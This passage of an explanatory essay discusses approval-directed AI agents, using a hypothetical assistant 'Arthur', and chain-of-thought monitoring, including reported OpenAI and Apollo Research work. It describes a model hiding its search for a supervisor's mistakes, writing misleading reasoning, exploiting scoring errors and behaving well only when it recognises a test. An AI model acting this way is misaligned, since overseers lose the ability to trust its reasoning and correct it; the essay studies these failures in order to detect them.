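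Arthur has an incentive to hide its search because it is rewarded for the quotation as well as for its thoughts. If it were scored only on its written steps, secretly searching Hugh's old quotation ratings would not raise its score. It might instead learn to write thoughts that look better to Hugh than they are. Ngo also doubted that ruling out bad thoughts could ever be enough to train a highly competent AI, because the designer must encourage actions that work. In practice, the designer would probably want to reward both the thoughts and the quotation, which would restore the incentive to hide the search.

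When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hoped to monitor the chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating users. As *OpenAI’s myopia keeps causing alignment problems* recounts, the company said that for this reason it couldn't train compliance with its policies, or users' preferences, onto the chain of thought. OpenAI has since reported experiments confirming that models can learn to produce misleading reasoning when training rewards the reasoning itself.

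In 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally broken its own rule by letting automated graders see the chain of thought during some training runs. These graders are language models whose scores help set the reward. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster ones, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

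So a limited amount of this training doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning useless as evidence. The accident is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a designer deliberately trained on Vᵢ, since she would use far more pressure and apply it to the thoughts she most wanted to see. OpenAI expects that enough pressure would make monitoring worse.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offers some reassurance, because a model that can't easily shape its reasoning is less able to keep an intention out of it. But training can give a model new abilities, so a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to shape it.

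In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under one guideline, automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders would still penalise models for exploiting a test environment, and live monitoring could pause a run before it caused harm.

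Developers who follow this rule give up the most obvious way to train on Vᵢ. They score what the model does and keep its thoughts as evidence. They may still select for runs in which alarming thoughts don't show if they discard every run in which a monitor finds such thoughts. That pressure is much weaker than a penalty at every training step, but it grows with the number of runs they discard.

Christiano's preference for Vᵢ remains a design goal. He wanted Hugh's approval to govern the agent's real internal decisions. A written account of those decisions is a substitute that becomes less reliable when designers train on it. Tools that could detect from a network's internal activity that it was searching for Hugh's mistakes would get closer to the real decisions. But training against what those tools detected could recreate the problem if the network learned to search in a form they didn't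 recognise.

### Choosing by approval or merely earning it

Three versions of Arthur could behave identically in training even though one chooses actions by what Hugh would approve of, another wants a high recorded score, and a third wants the studio to grow. To find out which kind of agent training has produced, a designer needs situations in which these and any other likely motives would lead to different actions.

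| Situation | Chooses by Hugh's approval | Wants a high score | Wants growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh says he now wants fewer clients, but the scoring hasn't changed | Looks for fewer clients | Goes on as before | Looks for as many clients as it can |
| Arthur learns of a scoring error that Hugh wouldn't want it to use | Leaves it alone and tells Hugh | Uses it | Uses it only if this helps the studio grow |
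| Arthur is sure that nobody will score the action | Acts as it did in training | Has no reason to do good work | Pursues growth, whatever Hugh would think |

Ngo suggested that if an agent's plan changes greatly when the supervisor starts paying more attention, the original plan was probably manipulative. An agent that chooses by V(a) would have little reason to change its plan, because V(a) is what Hugh would think of an action if he considered it properly, whether or not he is watching.

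If Arthur uses the scoring error once, that doesn't show whether it wants a high score or sincerely predicts that Hugh wouldn't mind. To find out, the designer could tell Arthur plainly that Hugh does mind and leave the error in place. An approval-directed Arthur should then stop using the error, while one that wants a high score would have no reason to stop.

Detecting rare failures takes many trials. If Arthur used scoring errors in only 1% of the cases where it could, the designer would need about 300 such cases for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. A bigger obstacle is that an agent that wants a high score, or growth, might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds beyond which the developer must stop.

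Written reasoning can help here as long as nobody has trained on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If Arthur reasons "Hugh would hate this, but the score will go up", the designer can tell that it is putting the score ahead of what Hugh wants. If it reasons only about what Hugh would want, that is weaker evidence about its motive, and how much it helps depends on whether she has good reason to think a different motive would have shown up in the reasoning.

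Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes combining several kinds of evidence on a narrower question, whether a model ever tries to subvert its developers' efforts to align and control it. A developer would have to show that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during use inside the company, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need deep and lasting access to check these claims. Establishing all four would rule out an agent that tries to subvert its developers, the kind that makes it most urgent to know whether Arthur chooses by approval. It wouldn't settle whether Arthur does, because an agent that wants high scores may never find subversion worthwhile.
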